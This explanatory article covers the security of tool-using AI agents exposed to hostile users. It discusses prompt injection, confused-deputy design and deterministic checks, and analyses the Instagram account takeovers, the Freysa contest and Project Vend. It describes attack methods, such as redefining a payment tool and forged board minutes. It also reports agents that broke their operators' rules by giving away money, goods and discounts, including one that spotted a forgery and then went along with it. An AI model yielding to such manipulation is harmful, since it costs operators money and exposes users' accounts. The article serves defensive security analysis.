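# Why AI agents exposed to hostile users cannot be made fail-safe, and how the damage is limited

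## Tools, hostile users and what fail-safe means

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. The language model is a program that reads text and produces more text, one small piece (a token) at a time. A tool is a function in ordinary software that reads from or acts on a real system, such as a mailbox, an order database or a payment service. Companies build agents to answer customers, sort email, write and run code, and handle purchases. An agent's mistakes have effects outside the conversation, so a user who misleads one may get it to pay out money rather than just print nonsense, as a plain chatbot would.

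Many agents read text from people the operator cannot vet. Some of these people are hostile users, who have permission to talk to the system and try to turn it against its operator or other users. Other attackers never talk to the agent but write text that it later reads. No known method makes a language model immune to either group, but engineers can build the surrounding software so that a successful manipulation does little damage.

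### From a message to a payment

An online shop's support agent might have three tools, which look up orders, issue refunds and send emails. A customer writes that order 4417 never arrived and asks for a refund.

1. The shop's application sends the model a request containing the developer's instructions, a description of each tool and the customer's message. All the text that the model reads before it produces its next output is its context.
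2. The model produces a tool call, which names the look-up tool and gives 4417 as the order number.
3. The application reads the call and runs the database query.
4. The application sends a new request with everything from the old one, plus the call and the result of the query. Here the result is that the courier has recorded the parcel as lost.
5. The model produces another tool call, this time for a refund on order 4417. The application runs that too, and the cycle goes on until the model produces an ordinary reply.

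*How tool use works*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains that the model emits a structured request, which other software carries out, and "never runs anything on its own". OpenAI's equivalent guide for the GPT models, *Function calling*, describes the same cycle and lists refunds for lost orders among its examples of tools. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the request consists of an identifier, the tool's name and a set of arguments that fit the tool's schema, the developer's specification of the arguments the tool takes.

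Each new request repeats the earlier messages, so a sentence the customer typed at the start is still in the context when the model produces the refund call. The context also includes the tool's results. Anthropic's format puts them in a message with the user's role, although a label marks them as results.

The model normally chooses which tool to call and with what arguments. Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* explains that because the user can enter any prompt, the model has to determine when a function call is needed. The developer decides whether to add a check before the call is executed. The ready-made helper in Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* runs tools when the model calls them, and Anthropic directs developers who want human approval or conditional execution to write the tool-calling loop themselves.

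### Three ways in

The most obvious way for a customer to influence the refund call is through their own message. They can claim to be a supervisor testing the system, or write that the shop changed its refund policy this morning. Security researchers call it prompt injection when a model follows text as an instruction even though the text came from someone with no authority to give one. The injection is direct when the text arrives in the user's message.

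An attacker can also place instructions in content that the agent reads, which is called indirect injection. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter has a language model score job applications, and a candidate hides an instruction in a CV to approve it for interview. The model follows the instruction instead of assessing the CV. The NCSC is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and withholds most of its staff's surnames, as The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* explains. In the shop, the hidden instruction could sit in an email or in the delivery notes on an order. Its writer needs no access to the agent, and the victim may be the user who is talking to the agent at the time.

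The remaining route is to give the agent a false fact, without any illegitimate instruction. If the shop's policy is to refund any parcel that the courier has recorded as lost, and somebody forges the record, the agent will pay the refund exactly as its developer told it to. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* describes a similar fraud, from long before language models, against one of Britain's largest banks. The bank's cash machines had to work while its mainframes were busy overnight, so it wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, where a machine could check it offline. A criminal with a card encoder changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, typed his own PIN and drew the victim's money. He didn't need to break the encryption, because nothing tied the PIN to the account number, which the machine didn't verify.

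A filter for suspicious instructions would find none on that card or in the forged courier record. The important thing there is who was able to write the fact. A model that perfectly followed its operator's instructions, and no one else's, would still pay.

### What a railway signal does when the power fails

Engineers call a device fail-safe if it is left in a harmless state when it fails, not if it never fails. The textbook example is a railway signal. Current through a relay holds the signal at green while the line ahead is clear. If a wire breaks or the battery runs flat, the current stops and the signal turns red. This stops trains unnecessarily but doesn't cause a collision.

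Signal engineers call this the closed circuit principle. *49 C.F.R. § 236.786 Principle, closed circuit* defines it as a design in which interrupting a normally energised circuit causes the controlled function "to assume its most restrictive condition". The US signal rules in eCFR's *Part 236* (1968) require this design, with one narrow exception, for every control circuit that affects train safety. They also forbid designs in which a burnt-out lamp produces a more permissive signal than intended.

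A fail-safe design needs a harmless state, and a fault must lead to that state automatically, without anyone first noticing that something is wrong. Which state is harmless depends on the danger. A door that unlocks when the power fails lets people escape a fire, but it also lets a burglar in. For the support agent, a reasonable candidate is to pay nothing and pass the case to an employee, although an honest customer then has to wait.

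The second condition can fail even on the railway. A stray wire from another circuit may touch the relay's wire and keep it energised while a train stands on the line ahead. The signal then shows green, which railway engineers call a wrong-side failure. The closed circuit principle doesn't prevent this, because the relay is still receiving current, though from the wrong source. The US rules deal with stray current separately. Railways must keep most such circuits free of earth faults carrying 75 percent or more of the current that would hold a safety device in its permissive state, and they must secure the equipment housings against unauthorised entry. The signal's protection against someone who would deliberately energise the relay with a battery therefore depends largely on a lock. The support agent has no equivalent of the locked housing, because the service exists to let strangers put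 text into it.

### A manipulated call looks like any other

A manipulated agent fails by taking a harmful action. Suppose a hostile user persuades the support agent to refund an order that arrived safely. The model's output names the refund tool and gives a valid order number, and it can be identical to the call that an honest customer's complaint would have produced. The application receives it through the same channel and runs it. The system has a harmless state it could enter, but nothing triggers the switch.

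Checks on the form of the call do not change this. OpenAI offers a strict mode in which calls reliably match the tool's schema, and recommends that developers always switch it on. In the shop, strict mode would ensure that the refund call contains an order number where the schema requires one, but not that this customer should have a refund on that order. Ordinary code can detect some failures, such as a call to a tool that does not exist, a database error, or a refusal, which Anthropic's interface reports with a dedicated marker. The application can then fall back on a safe state. But when a hostile user's attempt ends in a refusal or an error, the attack has not yet succeeded.

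A fail-safe model would produce harmless output whenever someone manipulated it. This would require some event that happens every time a manipulation succeeds, just as current stops every time a wire breaks, and no known method provides one.

A more modest goal is a system that fails safely, in which the model may produce any call and the surrounding code limits what the call can do. OpenAI's guide advises developers not to have the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. The guide's stated reason is to lighten the model's work, but the practice also limits what a call can do. If the customer has already picked an order from a menu, the refund tool should have no order-number parameter, and code should supply the number.

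The shop's code can also confirm that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, send the money only to the card that paid, and mark the order as refunded so that it cannot be refunded again. Deterministic checks like these are rules in ordinary code outside the model, and they give the same answer whatever the conversation contains. A hostile user can still cheat the shop out of the price of his own purchase, but he cannot get a refund on another customer's order. Such checks cover only what someone can write as a rule about data the code can trust, so they cannot establish whether a parcel really went missing if the only evidence is the customer's word.

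### Good averages and chosen inputs

The shop would presumably test its agent before launch. Suppose it replays 10,000 past conversations and finds one wrong refund. In ordinary trade, the shop can then expect about a hundred wrong refunds in a million similar conversations, and it can weigh their cost against the wages it saves.

The figure is a poor guide to the risk from a hostile user, who searches for a message that works and then sends it every time. If f(x) is the probability that input x leads to a harmful call, the shop's test estimates the average of f(x) over the inputs D that ordinary customers send, E<sub>x∼D</sub>[f(x)]. Security depends on the maximum of f(x) over the set A of all inputs an attacker can send, max<sub>x∈A</sub> f(x). If the bad inputs are rare enough in ordinary use, the average can be arbitrarily close to zero even when the maximum is 1. More testing on ordinary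 conversations makes the estimate of the average more precise but leaves the maximum unknown.

Repeated attempts raise a hostile user's chance of success. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of succeeding and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 63 percent after a hundred attempts (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>) and more than 99 percent after five hundred. Independence is a simplification, since a user who learns from each refusal will do better than this and one who keeps repeating a hopeless idea will do worse.

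Anderson and Needham's title comes from this contrast between Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by accident, and Satan's computer, where an opponent arranges the faults so that answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier, in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, adds that the adversary does this "again and again". The overnight cash machines would have passed any trial with honest customers, because those customers' cards carried their own account numbers.

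Anderson and Needham were writing about cryptographic protocols, in which two or three parties exchange perhaps two to five short messages to establish each other's identity. Denning and Sacco proposed such a protocol in 1982, and only in 1994 did Abadi notice that the recipient of a message could use it to impersonate the sender to a third party. Specialists overlooked a flaw in that small a design for twelve years, so passing every test is weak evidence that an agent that accepts any text has no flaws.

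### The confused deputy

Computer security has called the support agent's predicament the "confused deputy" problem since the 1980s. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story, which Hardy calls nearly true, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) in a directory called SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language, and Tymshare gave it a licence to write files in SYSX so that it could save those statistics.

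The company's billing records were also in SYSX. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for his debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX. The debugging output replaced the billing records. The access check worked as designed, but the user had got a program with more privileges to overwrite a file he had no right to touch.

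Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources. It wrote statistics under its own authority and debugging output under the user's, but had no way to specify which authority applied to which file. Making the compiler refuse all writes to SYSX could block users with legitimate reasons to write there, and protecting only the billing file would leave other sensitive files in the directory exposed. Tymshare added a way for a program to specify which of its two authorities it was using, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy's solution is the capability, a single token that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for his output file, and since he has none for the billing file, he cannot name it as a target.

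The shop's support agent is a deputy in this sense, because it holds the shop's authority to pay refunds and takes requests from people who lack that authority. A refund tool that accepts any order number repeats the compiler's mistake, because it applies the shop's authority to whichever order the customer names. If code has already restricted the tool to the customer's own order, it works much more like Hardy's capability.

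The compiler's behaviour was fixed, and a programmer could in principle list every place where it wrote a file, but a language model's choice of call depends on everything in its context. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues that engineers can repair the classical confused deputy problem but can only reduce this one. For the same reason, he rejects the comparison with SQL injection, an older attack on databases that has a proper cure.

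### Assume that the attacker holds the tools

If nobody can be sure which tool calls a hostile party can trigger, an operator needs another way to judge the risk. In a post for the NCSC on 8 December 2025, David C wrote that when a system calls tools based on a model's output, the impact of prompt injection is the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

For the shop, this means ignoring the model and assessing what an attacker could do if he controlled the three tools directly. If the look-up tool accepts any order number, he can read every customer's address. With the email tool, he can write to anyone in the shop's name. With both, he can email himself the address list, so the shop has to assess the tools together. If the look-up tool returns only the logged-in customer's orders and the email tool writes only to that customer's registered address, the attacker can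 do far less damage. Replacing the model with one that resists manipulation better would make the worst case less likely but no less severe.

The principle gives planners an upper limit on harm. It does not estimate how often attacks will succeed, and a successful attack may do no harm. An attacker may get the agent to call a tool without controlling the arguments, or the tool may return nothing of value. For example, a hostile user who tricks the support agent into looking up his own order learns only what he could have read on his account page.

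## Meta's support assistant and the stolen Instagram accounts

In March 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, launched a support agent that could reset users' passwords. By the end of May, strangers had used Meta's AI support to take over Instagram accounts, perhaps as many as 20,000 of them. David C recommends judging an agent by what an attacker could do with direct control of its tools. With a tool that sends password reset links to any address, an attacker could take over every account that had no further protection. Meta blames a bug in ordinary code, while its critics blame the decision to let a chatbot handle identity at all.

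### What the assistant was for

Instagram users who lost access to their accounts had long struggled to get help. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site about computer crime, quotes a security blog's estimate that recovering a locked account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) described simpler recovery procedures and mentioned that the company was testing an AI support assistant on Facebook.

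Meta (2026) announced the wider launch in March, promising help at any hour and replies typically within five seconds. The assistant would answer questions and, at the user's request, report a scam, change privacy settings, update a profile or reset a password. Meta offered these actions on Facebook first and planned to add them to Instagram later. It had also begun to offer the assistant to people who could not log in to either service, starting with selected cases in the United States and Canada.

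People who can't log in are the hardest customers to serve safely. The online shop could restrict refunds to the logged-in customer's own orders because the login had already established who the customer was. Account recovery has to establish identity some other way, and a thief will claim to be a locked-out owner, just as the real owner does.

### How the reset link reached a stranger

Krebs on Security describes a video in which hackers demonstrated the method. The attacker used a VPN to make his connection appear to come from near the account owner's home. He started a password reset, opened the support chat and asked the assistant to link the account to his own email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address. CPO Magazine explains that once he had passed the code back, Instagram let him reset the password. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*,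 the first report of the thefts, shows that a short, polite request was enough.

Meta gave its own version of events on 5 June in a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, *Incident Notification* (2026). The letter describes the tool as an AI-assisted system for people locked out of Instagram and calls it High Touch Support, a name that does not appear in Meta's launch announcements. Users could ask the system to email them a password reset link. It should have rejected the request if the address they gave differed from the one on the account, but it did not properly compare the two and sent the link to whatever address the requester supplied.

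The hackers' video shows a code and Meta's letter describes a link, but the flaw is the same. Using an emailed code or link proves that a person controls the mailbox. It is evidence that they own the Instagram account only if the mailbox already belonged to the account's owner. The British bank's overnight cash machines similarly did not tie the PIN to the account number.

### Six weeks

Meta's filing with the state of Maine, published in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. Some hackers may have known of the flaw earlier. MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) cites 404 Media's finding that they had known of it since March, the month of the launch. The first break-in could still have happened in April, but Meta has not explained how it arrived at its date.

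Krebs on Security reports that word of the method spread through several Telegram channels on Sunday 31 May. That weekend, intruders posted pro-Iranian images on the dormant Obama White House account and the account of the US Space Force's chief master sergeant. Meta confirmed the White House break-in but disputed that the intruders had used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Other thieves wanted short usernames, which collectors buy. The hackers behind the video claimed that the names they had taken would sell for a total of more than half a million dollars.

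Meta has not said what alerted it. The delay is awkward because the company's March announcement had advertised a different AI system that recognised a takeover from a login at a new location followed by a password change and profile edits. An attacker who appears to be in the owner's home town does not produce the first signal, and a customer who has just recovered an account would be expected to change the password too.

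According to its letter, Meta disabled the tool the day it learned of the problem, cancelled every outstanding reset link that the faulty path had produced, and required a security check before anyone could use a potentially affected account. It promised to fix the address comparison before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery procedures on its other platforms, but it gave no relaunch date. Claim Depot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) lists further notices to California and Vermont. No lawsuit or regulatory action over the incident appears to have become public.

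### How many accounts

Meta reported on the Maine form that 20,225 people were affected, 30 of them in Maine. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, in the newsletter this week in security, broke the news of the filing and gave the figure as "at least 20,225". The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* uses both "at least" and "upper bound".

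The Nebraska letter is more helpful because Meta explains how it counted that state's 37 users. It counted people whose password someone had reset through the tool, who had not turned on two-factor authentication, and whose account an unauthorised person had probably entered. Meta calls 37 an upper bound because some of the logins may have been by the accounts' owners. The same Meta lawyer submitted both filings, so the company probably counted the same way in both. If it did, "up to 20,225" is the right wording.

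Even so, 20,225 is an upper limit only on break-ins that fit Meta's definition, which leaves out anyone whose password an attacker changed without then getting into the account. The figure may also include people outside the United States. Claim Depot takes all 20,225 to be Americans, but the Maine form has a field for the total and doesn't mention a country. Maine and Nebraska together have about 3.4 million inhabitants and 67 of the affected users, and at that rate the whole United States would have fewer than 7,000. Many victims may have lived abroad, or thieves may have found more accounts worth stealing in bigger states, but data from two small states can't show which.

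### Did two-factor authentication hold?

Two-factor authentication requires a second proof at login besides the password, such as a code from the owner's phone. Meta wrote that the intruder could log in only "if the account holder had not enabled two-factor authentication". Krebs on Security reports that the hackers who released the video also said their method failed against every account with a second factor, even though they had reason to exaggerate its reach.

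Several early reports contradict this. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* cites security researchers who said that accounts with two-factor authentication were also taken over, and CPO Magazine mentions victims who said the same. The most specific claim comes from Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee. According to Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*, she said that someone had taken over a secondary account of hers even though it had two-factor authentication.

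Some of the conflict may come from wording. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, wrote that changing the email address let the hackers "successfully complete two-factor authentication". He seems to have meant the emailed code, which is part of the recovery procedure and not the owner's second factor, but a reader could easily conclude that the second factor had failed.

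The reset itself may account for other reports. According to Meta, the faulty path sent a link regardless of the account's login settings, and the second factor was required only when the attacker tried to log in with the new password. An owner with two-factor authentication could therefore find that her old password no longer worked and reasonably believe that an attacker had entered her account, even though he had been unable to log in. This would not explain Wong's secondary account if, as she said, someone took it over.

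Meta's total of 20,225 accounts cannot settle whether a second factor stopped this method, because the company counted only accounts without one. The second factor probably did stop it, since Meta and the attackers both said so despite their opposing interests. But nobody outside Meta has published evidence that would rule out exceptions.

### Takeovers after the announced fix

On Monday 1 June, Andy Stone, Meta's vice-president of communications, said the company had resolved the issue. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, wrote that more users reported losing their accounts the next day, and that members of the Telegram channels claimed the method still worked. Android Authority wrote that Wong's accounts were hit after the announcement, and that Esther Crawford, a director of product management at Meta, reportedly lost a five-letter username. Members of one Telegram channel said Meta had only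 removed the button that opened the support chat, and that scripts could still reach the assistant.

If they were right, Meta's letter is wrong to state that the company disabled the tool and removed the faulty code path from production on 31 May. The letter carries more weight than a spokesman's post because a company takes a legal risk if it misleads an attorney general. People who sell stolen usernames, however, profit when buyers believe that the supply continues. The repair would also have looked like an attack to many users. Stone warned that some would receive password reset notices and that others would face security questions when they logged in. Some owners will also have discovered only on Tuesday that their accounts had been stolen the previous week.

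None of this disproves the claims. Android Authority had asked Meta whether the method still worked, but Meta had not yet answered. Malwarebytes' *Meta's AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) repeats a report of another attack, in which a modified copy of the Instagram app sent the assistant hidden characters meant to manipulate it. No one appears to have confirmed that report either. Takeovers through the same flaw may have continued, but this has not been proven.

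### A missing comparison, or a chatbot with too much authority

Meta says the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", but a bug in "a separate code path" left the email address unverified. On this view, a programmer's mistake outside the model caused the damage.

Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, accepts that Meta has probably blocked this particular tactic, but argues that there are many others, that nobody can block them as a class, and that such chatbots "are not trustworthy enough for this application". Malwarebytes calls the assistant a confused deputy, with permission to change accounts but no instructions for verifying their owners. Aiden Sinnott, a researcher at the security company Sophos, classed the attack as a form of prompt injection, according to *Хакери зламали Instagram-акаунт Білого дому часів Обами через ШІ-помічника Meta*, a Ukrainian article on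 bzh.life that relays the Guardian's reporting.

The attackers asked the recovery assistant for a password reset and lied about who they were. The assistant exists to take such requests from people it does not know, so "prompt injection" seems the wrong name for the attack. Nothing in the reports shows that the attackers had to override the developer's instructions to the model, which makes the attack closer to the forged courier record than to the CV with a hidden command. This conclusion is provisional because Meta has not published those instructions. If they required the model to confirm ownership and it failed to, Schneier's argument is stronger.

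Meta's account of the incident does explain why such a plain request worked. If the code never makes a comparison, the check is missing for everyone, however they phrase the request, so an attacker needs no skill at persuasion. The incident is therefore weak evidence that language models are easy to manipulate, though there is plenty of other evidence for that.

The phrase "functioned as intended" is harder to accept. Meta already had the owner's email address on file, so the reset tool only needed to know which account the user meant, and the code could have looked up where to send the link. OpenAI advises against having the model fill in arguments that the application already has, and the address was one of these. If the tool had had no field for an address, the failure to compare addresses would have done no harm. Even if Meta's explanation is true in every detail, somebody designed the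 tool to take the destination of a security link from the person asking for it.

Both explanations lead to the same repair. If Meta is right, the system lacked a check in code, and Meta must add it. If Schneier is right, no amount of training will make the model reliable at verifying identity, so Meta must leave that task to code or to an employee who works outside the chat. Either way, proof of ownership has to come from a check whose result the conversation cannot alter. The model may pass on a reset request, but its output should not count as evidence that the requester is the owner.

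They disagree on whether Meta should relaunch the tool. If the code sends reset links only to the registered address, a hostile user who completely deceives the model can make Instagram send the real owner an unwanted email, which is a nuisance but does not let the attacker take over the account. Schneier's objection is convincing against a chatbot that decides who owns an account, but much weaker against one that can only pass requests to code that makes the decision.

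### Owners who have lost the mailbox

The registered email address does not help a customer who can no longer open that mailbox, or whose account a thief has already linked to a different address. According to the security blog that Krebs on Security quotes, relinking a lost email address is among the tasks Meta built the assistant to do. A strict comparison with the registered address would turn all these customers away, so a recovery service needs other evidence to help them.

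Meta had other evidence of who owned an account, but much of it failed to stop the attackers. MacRumors reports that the company appeared to judge ownership by location, which fits Meta's December statement that its systems had become better at recognising familiar devices and places. Meta had also introduced an optional selfie video to verify identity. In some cases Instagram asked the attackers for one, and Malwarebytes writes that they apparently made fakes from pictures the victims had posted on Instagram.

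| Evidence of ownership | What it establishes | How attackers fared |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the connection | The traffic seems to come from the owner's area | They used a VPN |
| Code sent to an address given in the chat | The person controls that address | They gave their own address |
| Selfie video, in some cases | The face resembles the owner's | They reportedly used AI-generated video |
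| Second factor | The person holds something registered before the dispute | By their own account, it stopped them |

Ordinary software presumably determined the location, so no wording in the chat could have changed the result. The location check still gave no protection, because anyone can rent a connection in the right town. A check must therefore run outside the conversation and also rely on something a stranger cannot supply. The second factor met both conditions. The owner had registered it while she still controlled the account, and the login software required it regardless of what the assistant had done.

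Some honest users will have lost access to their email account and never registered another way to recover their Instagram account. Any proof they can offer may be something a determined thief could fake. The safe response is to refuse them or make them wait for a careful review, but Meta wanted to eliminate that delay. A company that chooses speed instead should expect to hand some accounts to thieves.

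### Would a web form or a human have done better?

An ordinary web form with the same missing comparison would have failed in the same way. The attacker would have entered the victim's username and his own email address, and received the link.

A company would have been less likely to release a web form that let a stranger choose where the reset link goes. The box for the address would look wrong on the screen, and a tester who typed a false address into it would find the bug in a minute. In a chat, the user can mention an address at any point, and whether it reaches the reset function depends on tools that a reviewer can't see in the chat window. Tests with typical customers wouldn't reveal the problem either, because honest people tend to give the address already on their account. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026)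 reports that Meta said in March it was "rigorously testing" its new AI systems. The stated aims were to protect against bias and to ensure consistency and accuracy, and Meta did not mention attackers.

It is less clear that a human help desk would have done better. The Next Web says a human agent would have verified the caller's identity first, but the same article says username thieves used to bribe telephone company staff to transfer victims' numbers to them. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff, and as easy to trick. A human agent whose software could send a reset link anywhere could also have been fooled by a good story.

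A human employee could hardly have been fooled at the same rate. If Meta's figure is roughly right, the thieves took about 460 accounts a day for 44 days. If each call took ten minutes, which is a guess, these calls alone would have kept nine or ten employees busy full-time, and one of them might eventually have noticed how many callers wanted their link sent to a new address. The assistant answered within seconds, day and night, and an attacker who had learned the method from a video could rely on the same check being missing every time.

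The assistant also replaced the people victims might have turned to for help. Users who had lost their accounts told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human. One user quoted by CPO Magazine spent six hours trying, during which the support AI gave him four broken links in a row.

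## Agents persuaded to give away money and goods

The Instagram thieves hardly had to persuade the assistant, because the reset tool would send a link to any address. In two other public trials, attackers did have to persuade the agent, and they succeeded both times. One agent guarded a prize fund and the other ran a vending business. Little besides the model's own judgement, guided by written instructions, protected the money or the stock.

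### The Freysa contest

Freysa was an AI agent that held a fund of cryptocurrency, with instructions never to release it. Its developers opened it to the public as a game on 22 November 2024 and charged a fee for every message. According to Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, the agent had tools that could end the game by transferring the fund to the sender of a message.

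The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* reports that the first message cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78 percent more, up to a cap of $4,500. At that rate, the price doubled about every 89 messages. Seventy percent of every fee went into the fund, so it grew with each failed attempt.

A player won on 29 November, according to OECD's *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024). By then 195 players had made 482 attempts, the price of a message had reached $449.22 and the fund stood at $47,316.05, as The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* reports. Willison's dollar figures are slightly lower, perhaps because players paid in ether, whose dollar value changes daily. At the final price, a player who thought a message had even a 1 percent chance of working had good reason to send it.

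Freysa withheld the money in more than 99 percent of these exchanges, and the one exception cost the entire fund.

### What the winning message changed

The winner, who played as p0pular.eth, misled the model about its payment tool rather than arguing that the rule was wrong. According to The Decoder, he posed as someone with administrator access and stopped the agent from showing its security warnings. He then redefined the payment tool, approveTransfer, as the tool for accepting incoming money, and announced a $100 donation. The model called the tool to accept the donation, and the software paid him the fund.

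The rule against releasing money was still in the context when the model called the tool. The winner's message had led the model to misunderstand what the tool did, so calling it no longer seemed to break the rule. The tool itself was unchanged, and the software that executed the call never read the conversation. The tool's name may have helped him, since one can approve an incoming or an outgoing transfer. A clearer name might have stopped this message from working, but it would not have stopped one that used a different story.

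He could also prepare before paying for a message. Willison is sceptical of such contests when the developer's instructions are secret, but Freysa's instructions and source code were public, so any player could learn what the tool was called and what the model had been told about it.

Leaving out the transfer tool would have enforced the rule perfectly, but the contest required an agent that could make the transfer. A company takes the same risk unnecessarily if it gives its agent a tool for something the agent must never do and forbids the action only in the instructions.

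### A shop in Anthropic's office

Project Vend tested an agent on more ordinary business. Anthropic ran it with Andon Labs, a startup that lets AI agents manage small companies and studies what goes wrong. In the first phase, in 2025, a Claude Sonnet 3.7 model nicknamed Claudius ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat service.

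The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. Anthropic writes that Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. It was much easier to persuade on discounts and free goods. Employees talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, which other customers then used to get their own quotes reduced. It also gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When one employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25 percent off even though they made up 99 percent of its customers, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

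Anthropic suggests that training as a helpful assistant made the model far too willing to grant requests. This fits the contrast with the refusals, since developers train models at length to refuse dangerous requests, whereas a request for a discount looks like something a helpful assistant should grant.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes the same weakness across seven vending machines at AI and related companies, with more than 500 users and six language models. At each site, users usually tried to trick the agent several times a day. Agents gave discounts despite explicit instructions not to, and none made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from Andon Labs.

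In the most expensive example, an agent running on Claude 4 Sonnet offered customers $50 of store credit for $1. A customer asked for a thousand of these, and the agent agreed to give him $50,000 of credit for $1,000. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he had just received. Andon Labs puts the loss at $49,000, but most of this was on paper. When someone asked whether the promotion was financially viable, the agent calculated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,000, against $40 of revenue. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled orders from the promotion.

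### Three weeks in a newsroom

Anthropic's employees eventually grew tired of teasing Claudius, so the company lent the system to reporters. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), by Joanna Stern, describes the trial, which began in mid-November and lasted three weeks. Claudius started with $1,000 and instructions to make a profit. Any price it chose went straight to the machine's touch screen.

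The newsroom's first version of Claudius ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It kept to its rules while only a handful of colleagues were in the Slack channel. It wrote that it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions, and turned down cigarettes because they require a licence and an age check.

Then nearly 70 journalists joined. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. It then announced a two-hour event at which everything would be free. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, told Claudius that it had broken a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius set every price to zero, although Barry had made up the rule and it had nothing to do with pricing.

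Around the same time, the agent approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. By then the business was more than $1,000 in the red. The article's headline puts the loss at hundreds of dollars, perhaps because the newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

An approval step protects money only if the person approving purchases wants to protect it. In this version, Stern had to approve every purchase. The PlayStation arrived, so she evidently approved it. She was running an experiment and presumably wanted to see what would happen.

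### The supervising agent

Anthropic had already tried to make its office shop stricter by adding a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Seymour set sales targets, and Claudius had to bring financial decisions to Seymour. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that discounts then fell by about 80 percent and the number of items given away fell by half.

Much of the generosity shifted to refunds, which tripled, and store credits, which doubled. Both gave up the whole of the revenue. Seymour refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers but granted about eight times as many. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started to make money despite its chief executive. It also notes that the two agents were the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed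 in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead before a colleague told them that US law has banned such contracts since 1958.

The newsroom also received Seymour, in a second version based on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. For a while Claudius rejected price cuts and special requests. Long then returned with a document stating that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose purpose included fun for the paper's employees. She added minutes of an invented board meeting at which the board suspended Seymour's authority to approve decisions and stopped all profit-making sales.

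Claudius recognised the forgery and told Seymour that the minutes appeared to be fabricated and that this looked like fraud. Seymour also responded sensibly, saying that Long had to get one of four named people to confirm the meeting and that Claudius should accept no orders based on the minutes until then. But after the two agents discussed it further, Seymour accepted the board's decision, and everything was free again.

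The agents had identified the attack and proposed a check, but only in a chat message, and no software kept the prices fixed until a confirmation arrived. One of the four people was named Rob, presumably the Rob Barry who had already talked Claudius into charging nothing, so the check might have failed even if the agents had insisted on it. This version could place orders of up to $80 without human approval, but that limit did not apply to giving away stock already in the machine.

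### Why a written rule gives way

A developer's instructions and a customer's arguments both reach the model as text in its context. Training can teach the model to give the developer's instructions more weight, but it still has to interpret them and decide whether they apply, and everything else in the context can affect the result. Long changed how Claudius interpreted the setting in which it applied its instructions, and Freysa's winner changed how Freysa interpreted a tool.

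Andon Labs found that the same flexibility can help the operator. When its employees or friendly customers reminded an agent of its profit goal and asked whether a plan was realistic, the agent usually became more careful. Like the customers' pressure, the reminder worked because it was recent text relevant to the next decision. Its effect could therefore wear off, as when Claudius brought back the discount codes it had just abolished.

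Long conversations may make this worse. Anthropic and Andon Labs told the Journal that Claudius might have unravelled because its context had filled with instructions, history and chat, which made it easier for the model to lose track of its goals. This explanation is plausible after three weeks of messages from dozens of people. If it is correct, a customer can weaken the instructions just by continuing to talk.

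If the checkout software had rejected any price below what the shop paid for an item, the touch screen would still have charged customers even if Claudius had announced a free event. In the second phase at its own office, Anthropic let Claudius see what each item had cost. This made it less likely to sell at a loss by mistake, but did not prevent it from setting a price below cost.

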